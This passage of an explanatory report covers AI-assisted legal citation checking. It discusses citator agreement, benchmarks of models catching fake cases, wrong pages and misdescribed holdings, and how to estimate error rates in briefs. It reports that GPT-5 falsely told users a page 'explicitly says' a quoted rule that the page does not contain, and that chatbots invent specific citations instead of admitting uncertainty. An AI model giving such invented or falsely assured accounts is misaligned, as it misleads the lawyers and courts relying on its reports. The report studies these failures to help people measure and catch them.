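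Narrow criteria probably explain part of the improvement since the Polish exam, though the models also changed. A model can check fairly reliably whether an answer mentions a particular statute or says that a particular case was overruled, because a lawyer has already done the legal research. But the criteria cover only the errors the lawyer anticipated, so an answer can meet all of them and still cite an overruled case that nobody thought to list. Drozdov and colleagues' separate source check would catch a broken link or a link to the wrong authority, but not a working link to a case that is no longer good law. Lawyers should therefore still read a sample of the answers that a model grader passes, using the questions on status, rank and scope, and record their own marks before seeing the model's.

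## Using software to check citations

Software can do some of a lawyer's cite-checking. The easiest check is whether a case exists, followed by whether a quotation is accurate, then whether the case is still good law and supports the claim. The hardest is whether an answer gave the case the right weight. Lawyers have had help the longest with checking whether a case is still good law. According to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*, a publishing salesman named Frank Shepard set out in the 1870s to list every authority that cited a given case or statute, and his lists became the first citator. Some research products now run their AI answers through a citator, so the citator's mistakes can carry over into the answers.

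### How far the citators agree

Human editors still update or verify the status of cases in Shepard's and KeyCite, according to LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024). vLex and Paxton AI, two smaller research companies, released their own citators in 2024 but differed on whether to use human editors.

Editors can miss a case that has lost its legal basis if no later court has mentioned it. *KeyCite Overruling Risk* explains that Thomson Reuters uses AI to put an orange warning on cases that rely on a decision that is no longer valid, even if no later decision directly invalidates them. The warning also marks the paragraphs most at risk. This could help with errors like the one involving *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had a positive symbol in Shepard's even though it described a standard from an overruled case.

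Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the best-known test of citators' accuracy in 2018. He started by looking up 73 published Ninth Circuit decisions from January 1984 in Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite (Bloomberg Law's citator). At least one of the three reported negative treatment in 357 pairs of cases, each made up of an older decision and a later one that cited it. Hellyer then read the later opinions and judged the treatment himself.

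All three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs, or 15 percent. They agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40 pairs, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), which quotes the study at length to promote a rival citator. In Hellyer's judgment, Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds.

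The 15 percent figure makes the citators look less reliable than they are. Hellyer counted only pairs that at least one citator had marked as negative, so pairs that all three correctly left unmarked don't count as agreement, and one citator's mistake is enough to create a disagreement. Most of the treatments were also mild. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, reused 239 of the pairs to test language models. In 132 of these, the later court had distinguished the older case, which leaves it in force. The later court had overruled or reversed the older case, or recognized that it was no longer good law, in only 30.

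The citators' mistakes about overruled cases are more worrying. The US Supreme Court later overruled four of the cases in Hellyer's sample, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Each citator mislabeled at least one of the four overrulings, and one citator mislabeled three. These mistakes could also lead to wrong labels for other cases. Four cases are too few to rank the citators, but they show that a lawyer can check an overruled case and see a label as mild as "distinguished."

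Hellyer's sample came from one court in one month, and the citators have changed since 2018. Newer comparisons come mainly from vendors. LexisNexis reports that Shepard's put a symbol on 98.7 percent of 1,000 cases, while KeyCite left 77.3 percent without a flag. These figures measure how often each service displays a symbol, including positive ones, not whether the symbols are right. Filevine released its own AI citator in September 2026 and says its testing confirms Hellyer's findings, but its letter gives no error rate for the new product.

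Checking two citators is a sensible precaution when an argument depends on an authority. Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian, gave similar advice in 2013 after comparing the related cases that KeyCite and Shepard's listed for 90 decisions and finding that only a third of the results overlapped.

### Looking up cases and quotations

A chatbot without a database is a poor substitute for looking up a citation. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models descriptions of legal problems from real opinions and asked them to name the cases the courts had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94 percent of low-scoring answers in this and two similar tasks gave a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty. The models did better at spotting a wrong volume or page number in a citation they were shown, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which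 ranked first overall, still scored only 45.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave models a database to search. Their test, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 passages. The researchers took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of those passages. The other 300 contain a language model's statement of a case's holding, which is usually wrong. The researchers set aside 390 passages for the final test. For each passage, GPT-5 could take up to 30 steps to look up citations in CourtListener, search the text of opinions and search the web.

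GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Planted error | Caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 31 of 31 |
| The name and number belong to different cases | 57 of 57 |
| The quotation is altered | 40 of 42 |
| The case is misdescribed | 109 of 131 |
| The page number is wrong | 28 of 53 |

In an earlier summary, Liu and colleagues reported similar results overall (82.8 percent) and for misdescribed cases (84.0 percent), but only 18.2 percent for wrong page numbers. The page-number figure nearly tripled in the later version, so neither figure is a firm estimate. In both versions, wrong page numbers were by far the hardest errors for GPT-5 to catch.

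The researchers blame the databases for this, because official page numbers often appear only in Westlaw and Lexis. One brief cited pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* for two short quotations. GPT-5 found both quotations in the free copy of the opinion, but that copy had no page markers. A web search then turned up a court committee's document that gave page numbers for the quotations, and GPT-5 did not flag the citation.

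Missing page numbers probably don't explain all the failures. GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong page citations, but only about a fifth of the opinions retrieved across all the models using this search system lacked page numbers or usable text. In about half of the passages, GPT-5 also repeated a search that could not provide new information. It hit the 30-step limit before reaching a conclusion on 18 of the 49 errors it missed, so allowing more steps might help.

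### The cost in false alarms

GPT-5 caught most of the errors partly because it flagged so much, and only 41 percent of its flags pointed to a real error. The table compares it with two other checkers. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the researchers connected to CourtListener and the web.

| Checker | Errors caught | Flags that were right | False alarms per 100 correct flags |
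|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 58% | 37% | 171 |
| GPT-5 with search | 84% | 41% | 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 67% | 17% | 492 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% | 31 |

Claude Code would suit a lawyer who wants a short list of likely problems, while GPT-5 would be better for one willing to check every flag to avoid missing an invented case. Neither result supports filing a brief just because the software found nothing wrong.

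Some false alarms occurred because real cases were missing from the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. GPT-5 often looked elsewhere before deciding. For example, when it could not find the Westlaw number for *Walters v. Benedict College*, it searched the web, found another court document that cited the same number and accepted the citation.

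By a rough count, though, these 33 citations account for less than a tenth of GPT-5's false alarms. The share could be somewhat higher because GPT-5 could flag a citation, its quotation and its description separately. Even a complete free database would probably not prevent most of the false alarms.

Some apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. One brief cited volume 216 of a case reporter instead of volume 276. Liu and colleagues found more than ten such mistakes and corrected their answer key. Software can therefore help proofread even briefs written without AI.

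### Right case, wrong page

Verma tested whether models can tell if a source supports a claim when they are given the source. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. The model had to say whether the source supported the claim and explain why.

The citations came from court opinions and from briefs filed in the US Supreme Court. Verma changed only the citations in each paragraph, at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the next replaced it with another case cited earlier in the same document, and the hardest kept the case but changed the page. Verma tested thirteen models, one of them at two reasoning settings, for fourteen configurations in total.

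| Planted error | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case from the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

These results suggest that lack of access to page numbers is only part of the problem. The models Verma tested had the text of the cited page and still missed many wrong pages. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 60 percent of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 49 percent, and 82 percent in briefs, up from 64 percent. The briefs contained only 145 citations with page numbers, so small differences between models on them mean little.

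One example concerns the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which warnings given alongside a forecast can keep it from misleading investors. A court had quoted an earlier case, *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, for the idea that "statements must be analyzed in context." The quotation is on page 364, and Verma changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City and contains nothing about the doctrine.

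GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway. It wrote that the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context, and put that requirement in quotation marks, although page 371 contains no such sentence. GPT-5 gave a similar false assurance about two thirds of the times it missed a wrong page. A lawyer who read only the explanation would think the software had found the supporting passage.

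Some of these quotations may come from the model's training data rather than the page it was given. GPT-5 accepted a wrong page of *SEC v. Chenery* by quoting a line about "artistic refinement" that appears in the case but not on the page Verma supplied. Even when the quotation is real, relying on memory is a serious fault in a checker, because the model could also approve a famous rule that a court has since abandoned.

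Ordinary text search could catch many of the wrong pages. Most of the altered citations supported a direct quotation, and in 92 percent of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page. A program can compare a quotation with the cited page without any legal analysis, although it must allow for brackets, omitted words and scanning errors. It makes sense to run this comparison first and use a language model for claims that paraphrase their source.

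### A stricter prompt

Verma also tried telling the models to be more careful. The stricter prompt told them to confirm that any quoted words were on the page, to check support for the specific claim instead of the general topic, and not to write "expressly states" unless the page did. These are some of the results for court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught, plain prompt | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Sound citations flagged, plain prompt | Sound citations flagged, strict prompt |
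|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 78% | 35% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 69% | 12% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 73% | 13% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 52% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 68% | 11% | 14% |

The strict prompt raised every model's recall and false positive rate. Verma concludes that it made the models more skeptical in general without making them more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash well, since its false positive rate rose by more than its recall, but it understates the improvement in Claude Opus 4.6. The share of wrong pages that Opus caught rose by 15 percentage points, while the share of sound citations it flagged rose by only one point.

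The extra work for a lawyer depends on how many citations are wrong. Suppose a document has 100 citations with page numbers, and five of the pages are wrong. At these rates, the strict prompt would help Gemini 2.5 Flash find about four of the wrong pages instead of three, but its false alarms would rise from about 11 to 35. Claude Opus 4.6 would find between two and three instead of about two, and its false alarms would rise from about four to five. The strict prompt is worth using with Opus, but with Gemini the lawyer would check about 24 more sound citations to find one more wrong page.

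### Distinguished and criticized cases

Verma's smallest experiment comes closer to the way courts treat precedents. It starts with a paragraph that correctly cites one case. Verma replaced that citation with a citation to a second case, which the first distinguishes or criticizes. The second case is on a related subject but doesn't support the claim.

With the plain prompt, models caught 68 to 100 percent of these replacements. Most of the results suggest that such errors are easier to detect than wrong pages, although Verma suggests they may be even harder. The models had more trouble with sound citations involving distinguished or criticized cases. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about three quarters of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged none. Each group had fewer than 40 examples, and one had only 17 or 18, so a model with a perfect score on that group could still have an actual false positive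 rate of nearly 20 percent.

The experiment doesn't show whether models understand what it means to distinguish or criticize a case. A model could reject the replacement just because it doesn't contain the claim, regardless of how the other court had treated it. Testing that understanding would require a replacement that contains the claim but has lost some of its authority.

### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

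Researchers who plant errors can score answers reliably because they know what they changed, but some planted errors are easier to catch than those that occur in practice. Liu and colleagues gave the nonexistent cases in LePhantomCite citations to reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th," whereas chatbots often invent cases with a real reporter and a plausible page number. GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent cases may therefore somewhat overstate its ability to catch the ones chatbots invent.

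The score for misdescribed cases has a similar weakness. About three fifths of the misdescriptions in the full collection come from the 300 holdings written by language models. Of those 300, 258 are wrong, so a checker that flagged them all would be right 86 percent of the time without reading any cases. Briefs by competent lawyers contain a much smaller share of errors, so more of the same checker's flags would be false alarms. False alarms also limit how well an automated count can measure how common errors are.

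Planting realistic errors is difficult. Verma first asked a language model to make subtle changes to the paragraphs, but it often altered text belonging to other citations, so Verma changed the citations instead. Even then, the newly cited page can happen to support the claim. Verma's legal analysts usually, but not always, agreed that the altered citations were wrong, so some of the models' apparent misses may have been correct answers.

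Citing the wrong page is a different kind of mistake from giving a case the wrong weight. If the case supports the claim, a wrong page number only delays the reader by a few minutes, but a lawyer who relies on an overruled case may lose the argument even if the page number is right.

Verma acknowledges that a yes-or-no answer leaves out whether an authority is binding and how later courts have treated it. The prompt includes an instruction to consider the "jurisdictional relevance" of a citation, but the answer key doesn't account for jurisdiction. If a model followed that instruction and rejected a citation because it came from a court with no authority over the dispute, the test would count its answer as a false alarm.

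Stronger models have come out since both studies and may have closed part of the gap on wrong pages, where success depends on careful reading. But a better score on either test would not show that a model can judge how much weight an authority deserves, since neither test measures that.

### Tests that come closer to weight

Researchers have tested whether models can tell that a case has lost its force. In an early task from *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests, a model reads an excerpt and must say whether the excerpt overrules an earlier decision. *Large Legal Fictions* includes a harder task, in which models must recall the year a court overruled a case. Zhang and colleagues gave models whole Supreme Court opinions but tested only explicit overrulings.

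Demir and Canbaz also included milder treatments. They took Hellyer's labels, removed the pairs he considered ambiguous, and kept the 239 for which they could find the later opinion in CourtListener. They then asked four models to classify how the later court had treated the earlier case, using either five broad categories or about sixteen specific labels. For 46 pairs, more than one specific label counted as correct, because Hellyer had accepted any that a reasonable expert might choose.

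Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad categories, with 79.1 percent correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the specific labels, with 67.7 percent. Even a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65 percent on the broad categories, because that was a correct category for 156 of the 239 pairs.

The "invalidated" category, which covers overruled and reversed cases, matters most to a lawyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 21 of the 30 invalidated cases. Someone who relied on it alone would have treated the other nine as still having some authority. It also wrongly applied the label to about four other cases.

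Gemini's 21 percent error rate is not directly comparable to the one third of negative treatments that Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabeled, because the citators had to find the later cases as well as label them, while the models were given each pair. The categories also differed. The paper describes the models' input as selected paragraphs in one place and as the full opinion in another.

Some errors came from misidentifying what the court was criticizing. In one opinion, the court rejected a claimant's overly broad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model wrongly treated this as narrowing *Kail* itself. In another pair, a court complained that the rule from *In re Matthews* led to unfair results and declined to follow it. The model chose "criticized or questioned," while the answer key had "not followed." Demir and Canbaz reasonably consider both labels defensible.

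They also scored errors by severity, ranking the broad categories from 1 for a neutral mention to 5 for "invalidated." Calling an invalidated case neutral is a four-point error, while calling it criticized is a one-point error. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 points on average. This measure is more informative than plain accuracy, but it treats errors in both directions as equally bad. Mistaking an invalid case for a sound one does more harm than the reverse.

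Several tests use the word "holding" but don't measure whether a model can tell a holding from a dictum. In CaseHOLD, the multiple-choice test that Demir adapted, every option is worded as a holding. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, found that GPT-4o scored 0.744 out of 1 on CaseHOLD. Replacing the case names with invented ones hardly changed the results, so the models were probably not just remembering the cases.

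The right answer in such a test is whatever the citing court wrote. Demir, for example, asks the model which holding statement "the citing court gave for that case." If that court had mistaken a dictum for a holding, a model that repeated the mistake would score a point.

Researchers testing checking software have given less attention to whether an authority is binding. In Vals AI's study of research products, human graders took off points for sources from non-binding courts, so the study doesn't show whether software could notice the same fault.

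Researchers could plant errors of weight much as they now plant wrong page numbers. They could change "suggested" to "held," attribute a dissenter's sentence to the court, or replace a current case with an overruled one that makes the same point. They could also keep the passage the same and move the dispute to a different court. In the example of Dana Reyes and her repossessed car, "the Sixth Circuit's holding is binding here" is correct in a federal court in Ohio and wrong in one in California, so a checker that gave the same answer for both would fail the test.

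Checking whether one court's decisions bind another doesn't require a language model, because the rules are regular enough for an ordinary program to apply. The program would still need a citator to show whether the holding is in force, and a careful reader to decide whether the cited sentence is part of the holding.

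## Estimating how common the errors are

No study has measured how often AI-assisted legal work gives a real authority the wrong weight. The figures that circulate are counts of court decisions, most of which concern invented cases. A better estimate is possible for some of these errors, but it requires a random sample of citations and several hundred hours of expert grading.

### What the databases count

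Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI errors is the largest such collection. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and 2,334 in late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 2,184 entries the database had in October. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, including 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Many entries record only a warning, and 116 of the 587 lawyer entries are marked as leading to a professional sanction.

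The table counts Charlotin's error labels in 50 consecutive entries for decisions dated November 4 to 17, 2025. A decision can have several labels, and one of these has none.

| Label | Decisions with the label | Individual errors recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 39 (78%) | 61 |
| Misrepresented | 21 (42%) | 36 |
| False quotes | 15 (30%) | 24 |
| Outdated advice | 2 (4%) | 2 |

Only one label, "outdated advice", was specific to weighting errors. Two decisions had that label, and both also involved other faults. Because the sample contained only 50 decisions, the label's share of the whole database could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

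The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but part of the decline may reflect a delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and late November, more than the 117 it then had for the fourth quarter, so some of the new entries were probably for older decisions. The third-quarter figure may still rise. Even a real decline in invented cases would not show that errors of weight had declined too.

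### Why these counts are not rates

A faulty filing enters the database only if someone notices the error, a judge discusses it more than in passing and finds or implies that AI caused it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. Fabrication is more likely than misuse of a real case to pass most of these steps because it is easier to notice.

Differences in detection rates could reverse the order of the labels. Suppose that half of all filings with invented cases end up in the database, but only one in a hundred of those with outdated law. The 39 decisions on fabrication would then represent 78 filings, and the two on outdated law would represent 200. The real detection rates are unknown.

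Some weighting errors hurt the side that makes them. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. If an employer's lawyer calls a question open when binding precedent favors the employer, the employee's lawyer has no reason to point out the error. The judge may find the right precedent without mentioning the lawyer's mistake.

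It is also hard to attribute an error to AI. In 38 of the 50 decisions above, Charlotin lists the AI tool as "Implied", and only four name a tool. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn found that only 34 of 114 American cases involving lawyers identified the tool. An invented case is strong evidence of AI use, but not proof. Liu and colleagues mention a 2009 order in Puerto Rico that discusses a made-up citation. Lawyers cited overruled cases by mistake long before AI, so a judge who sees one has much less reason to suspect AI, and the decision may never qualify for the database.

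The database also can't show who makes the most errors. Pfefferkorn found that 90 percent of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less carefully or file more of the briefs in these courts. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files.

The British barrister Matthew Lee is unusually explicit about the limits of a similar collection. He reported a total of 76 on September 3 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*), and it reached 100 eight weeks later. He explains that the collection mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Entries also aren't necessarily separate judgments. People without lawyers account for 64 percent of the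 entries, but Lee cautions that this does not establish how their error rate compares with that of lawyers.

### The missing denominator

Turning a count of errors into a rate requires knowing how many filings were AI-assisted, which courts don't record. The total number of filings is large. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of people who sue without a lawyer, uses records of about 4.6 million federal civil cases and 46 million docket entries, which note events such as motions and orders. State courts add many more filings.

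Software that detects AI-written text can't yet supply the number reliably. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026), one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 percent, so lawyers who revise an AI draft may go uncounted.

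The Stanford researchers got a more defensible estimate by calibrating their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, as known examples of AI text, and on filings from before ChatGPT, as examples of human writing. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined, compared with almost none in 2022. *The New Pro Se* (2026) similarly examines federal complaints by people without lawyers, counting only the increase in AI-like text over the level before public AI tools. That increase was 13.9 percent for complaints not written on a standard form. These studies estimate how many complaints AI helped to write, not how many contain errors.

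Charlotin concludes that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered." That is reasonable for invented cases that judges notice, given how many documents people file, but it doesn't extend to errors of weight, which the database was not designed to find.

Fabrication is much easier to measure directly. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a check of 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. In law, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT models draft documents from 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or attached to the wrong case name was about 25 percent for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o version and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. These are true rates because the researchers knew how many citations they had checked, but an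 overruled case offered as good law would have counted as correct.

### How to measure a rate

Researchers need to define the population before estimating how common weighting errors are. A vendor could study all the answers its product gave in one month. An outside researcher could generate answers from a fixed set of questions, or study every brief filed in one federal district in 2026. Studying every brief avoids having to guess which ones were written with AI, but the estimate would also include human errors.

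The researchers would next draw documents at random and select a few citations from each. Taking every citation from a few long briefs would be less work but also less informative, since a careless lawyer tends to repeat the same mistake. They would then run a checker on all the sampled citations and have experts grade a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged ones, using a rubric that separates errors of status, rank and scope. The graders should not know which citations the checker flagged.

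Grading only the flagged citations would miss any errors the checker failed to flag. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of citations written by language models, shows the risk. Its automatic verifier matched human graders on only 46 percent of a hand-checked sample. A second model reviewed the 31,980 citations that the verifier had labeled fabricated or unverifiable, but the researchers accepted those labeled real without review. This shortcut had passed a test on earlier data but failed on the new data.

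### A worked example

Suppose 5 percent of the citations in a sample of 10,000 are faulty. The checker has a recall of 59.8 percent and a false positive rate of 13.1 percent, which are GPT-5.4's rates for wrong page numbers in court opinions. No checker has comparable published rates for errors of weight in general, so these figures only illustrate the method.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
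|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 299 | 201 | 500 |
| Sound | 1,245 | 8,255 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,544 | 8,456 | 10,000 |

About 19 percent of the flags are correct (299 of 1,544). The checker flags a much smaller share of sound citations than of faulty ones, but most flags are still wrong because there are 19 times as many sound citations. Using the flagged share of all citations as the error rate would give 15.4 percent, about three times the true rate.

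If the checker's recall and false positive rate are known, a formula can correct for this. The flagged share is made up of faulty citations that the checker caught and sound ones that it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = error rate × recall + (1 − error rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

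Here the correction gives (0.154 − 0.131) / (0.598 − 0.131), or 5 percent using the unrounded flagged share. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. The table shows what the researchers would conclude from the same 1,544 flags if they assumed slightly different rates.

| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed recall | Estimated error rate |
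|---|---|---|
| 13.1% | 59.8% | 5.0% |
| 14.1% | 59.8% | 2.9% |
| 12.1% | 59.8% | 7.0% |
| 13.1% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| 13.1% | 69.8% | 4.1% |
| 16.0% | 59.8% | Below zero |

If the assumed false positive rate is one percentage point too high, the estimated error rate falls from 5 percent to 2.9 percent. A ten-point error in recall changes the estimate less. Verma used about 2,000 citations from court opinions, so sampling error alone makes the false positive rate uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. That would put the estimated error rate anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent.

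Using rates measured on another kind of document can be worse. On legal briefs, the same model had a recall of 82.0 percent and a false positive rate of 14.4 percent. If 5 percent of the citations in a set of briefs were faulty, the model would flag 17.8 percent of all the citations. Researchers who corrected that figure with the rates for court opinions would conclude that 10 percent were faulty, twice the true rate.

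### How many citations experts must grade

Pinning down the false positive rate to within one point would take about 4,400 sound citations that experts had already graded. It takes far fewer to measure the error rate directly. For a simple random sample, the number needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

where *p* is the expected error rate and 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval. For 5 percent plus or minus 2 points, that is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456 citations. At half an hour per citation and with three graders, this would take about 680 hours of work.

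The checker can still reduce the work by showing where errors are concentrated. In the example, experts could grade 346 citations, 111 flagged and 235 unflagged, and get about the same precision as with 456 chosen at random. Suppose they found 21 faulty citations in the flagged group and 6 in the unflagged group. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 1,544 × 21/111, or 292, plus 8,456 × 6/235, or 216. The total is 508 faulty citations, an error rate of 5.1 percent. The experts measure the checker's mistakes on the sample itself, so this method doesn't rely on published figures for its accuracy.

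A checker this inaccurate saves only about a quarter of the grading. Each faulty citation found in the unflagged group also represents 36 in the full sample, so overlooking one would lower the estimate by 0.36 points.

These numbers are the minimum. If the sample included ten citations from each brief, and errors clustered moderately within briefs (a correlation of 0.1), the required sample would nearly double, from 456 to about 870. Estimating rare errors also requires a larger sample. If only 1 percent of citations had the wrong weight, a margin of 2 points would be too wide to be useful, and a margin of half a point would require about 1,500 citations.

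Expert graders also make mistakes, which distort the estimate more when faulty citations are rare. If graders caught every faulty citation but also marked 2 percent of the sound ones as faulty, they would report a rate of 6.9 percent when the true rate was 5 percent. A larger sample would not fix this, but requiring graders to name the authority behind each objection might.

### The human baseline

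Estimating how much AI contributed to these errors requires comparing the rate in 2026 briefs with the rate before lawyers used AI. Lawyers were already giving authorities the wrong weight then, as the government's lawyer did in *Precision Specialty Metals* (2003). A 2026 rate of 5 percent would suggest that AI increased errors if the 2019 rate was 1 percent, but not if it was 6 percent.

Liu and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were real mistakes by lawyers, and these are the closest thing to a baseline for citation errors. They list 17 clear mistakes in briefs filed between 2012 and 2021: seven misspelled case names (such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*), five inaccurate quotations, three wrong volume numbers and two wrong page numbers.

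The excerpts from these briefs contained roughly 4,200 citations. The 17 mistakes give an error rate of 0.4 percent if GPT-5 checked all the citations, or about 1.3 percent if it checked only the 30 percent set aside for the final test. Either figure is a minimum, since the researchers looked only at citations that GPT-5 had flagged, and only for certain kinds of error. None of the 17 concerned weight, but the researchers weren't looking for such errors, and the free database they used does not show whether a case is still good law.

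The same briefs could provide a real baseline. Experts would grade a random sample of the briefs' citations with the rubric they use for new briefs, judging each authority as of the day the brief was filed. Citators date each later decision that cites an authority, so the experts can ignore any issued after the filing.

A fair comparison would also need similar filers in both periods. *Pro Se Automation* reports that the share of federal civil cases brought without a lawyer rose from about 11 percent historically to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. Suppose that in both periods, 10 percent of citations by people without lawyers and 4 percent of citations by lawyers are faulty. If citations followed the same split as cases, the overall error rate would still rise from about 4.7 to 5.0 percent. Researchers should compare lawyers with lawyers, and ideally the same kind of brief in the same court.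 They should also measure the checker's accuracy separately for each period, since it may handle older documents differently.

Researchers would need about 6,700 graded citations from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the error rate from 4 to 5 percent. For an increase from 4 to 8 percent, they would need about 550 from each. A study with a realistic budget could therefore show whether AI had doubled the error rate, but not whether AI had raised it slightly.

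For a law firm choosing a research product, the more useful baseline is its own lawyers answering the same questions. Vals AI compared products with lawyers in 2025, but it reported average scores, which don't provide an error rate for either the products or the lawyers.

### Can weighting errors be measured at scale?

One argument that these errors can be counted automatically is that many questions about weight have an answer on record. Citators list overrulings, legislatures publish repeals, and every opinion names the court that issued it. A program could extract the citations from thousands of briefs and look up each case's court, date and later treatment, much as Yin's study checked scientific references. The program would make mistakes, but the estimate would still be usable as long as experts measured how often they occur.

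Existing results suggest this is feasible for status. In the test by Demir and Canbaz, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 21 of 30 invalidated cases and wrongly labeled about 4 of the other 209 as invalidated. If 1 percent of 10,000 citations relied on invalidated cases, a checker with those rates would correctly flag 70 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 190 others. Experts could review all 260 flags and a sample of the unflagged citations. The false positive rate might well be lower in ordinary briefs, because at least one citator had reported negative treatment for every case in that test.

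However, looking up a case's status and court would not be enough. A red flag may concern a point that the brief doesn't rely on, and an Ohio brief may properly cite a California ruling as long as it doesn't present the ruling as binding. The program has to determine how much weight the brief claims for each authority, which lawyers often leave unstated. It can easily detect the error when "The Sixth Circuit held" introduces a trial court's decision. But "Courts have held" before the same decision may be accurate, misleading or harmless, depending on which other authorities exist.

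The opposing argument is that questions about dicta and scope often have no correct answer, such as how far *Lapham* extends to cases with direct evidence. In the study by Drozdov and colleagues, pairs of attorneys disagreed on 17 percent of their decisions, even though the researchers had chosen questions they expected attorneys to agree on. If experts disagreed nearly as often about weight, a measured error rate of 5 percent might depend more on the choice of graders than on the tool's accuracy.

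Sampling citations also misses errors that don't appear in any single citation, such as understating *Lapham* or omitting the controlling case. To find them, an expert has to research the whole question, which can take hours, so they are the hardest errors to measure at scale.

Both arguments are right about different errors:

| Error | What researchers could report |
|---|---|
| A repealed statute or expressly overruled case given as current | A rate, once an expert confirms that the brief relies on the rejected point |
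| A decision attributed to the wrong court | A rate, mostly from a program |
| A nonbinding decision given as binding | A rate, once a reader establishes what force the brief claims for it |
| A weakened but not overruled precedent given full force | A range |
| A dictum given as a holding | A range |
| A holding applied too broadly | A rate for clear exceptions in a statute, otherwise a range |
| A controlling case omitted or understated | A rate or range from a smaller sample of whole questions |

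Combining errors of status and court rank with errors about dicta and scope into one overall rate would hide how much of it was in dispute. Suppose experts graded 1,000 citations and found 20 settled errors of status or court rank. All of the experts also objected to the treatment of dicta or scope in 10 other citations, and some but not all objected to 20 more. The study should report a settled rate of 2 percent for status and rank, and a range of 1 to 3 percent for dicta and scope. Otherwise, a vendor could advertise 2 percent and a critic 5 percent from the same grades.

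Comparing two products is easier than measuring either one's error rate, provided the same experts grade both on the same questions without knowing which product gave which answer. A strict grader would then raise both products' measured rates. If the experts' disputes left one product's error rate between 3 and 6 percent and the other's between 7 and 12 percent, the first would have done better on that sample however the experts settled them. If the ranges overlapped, the result could depend on which view of the disputed citations the buyer accepted.
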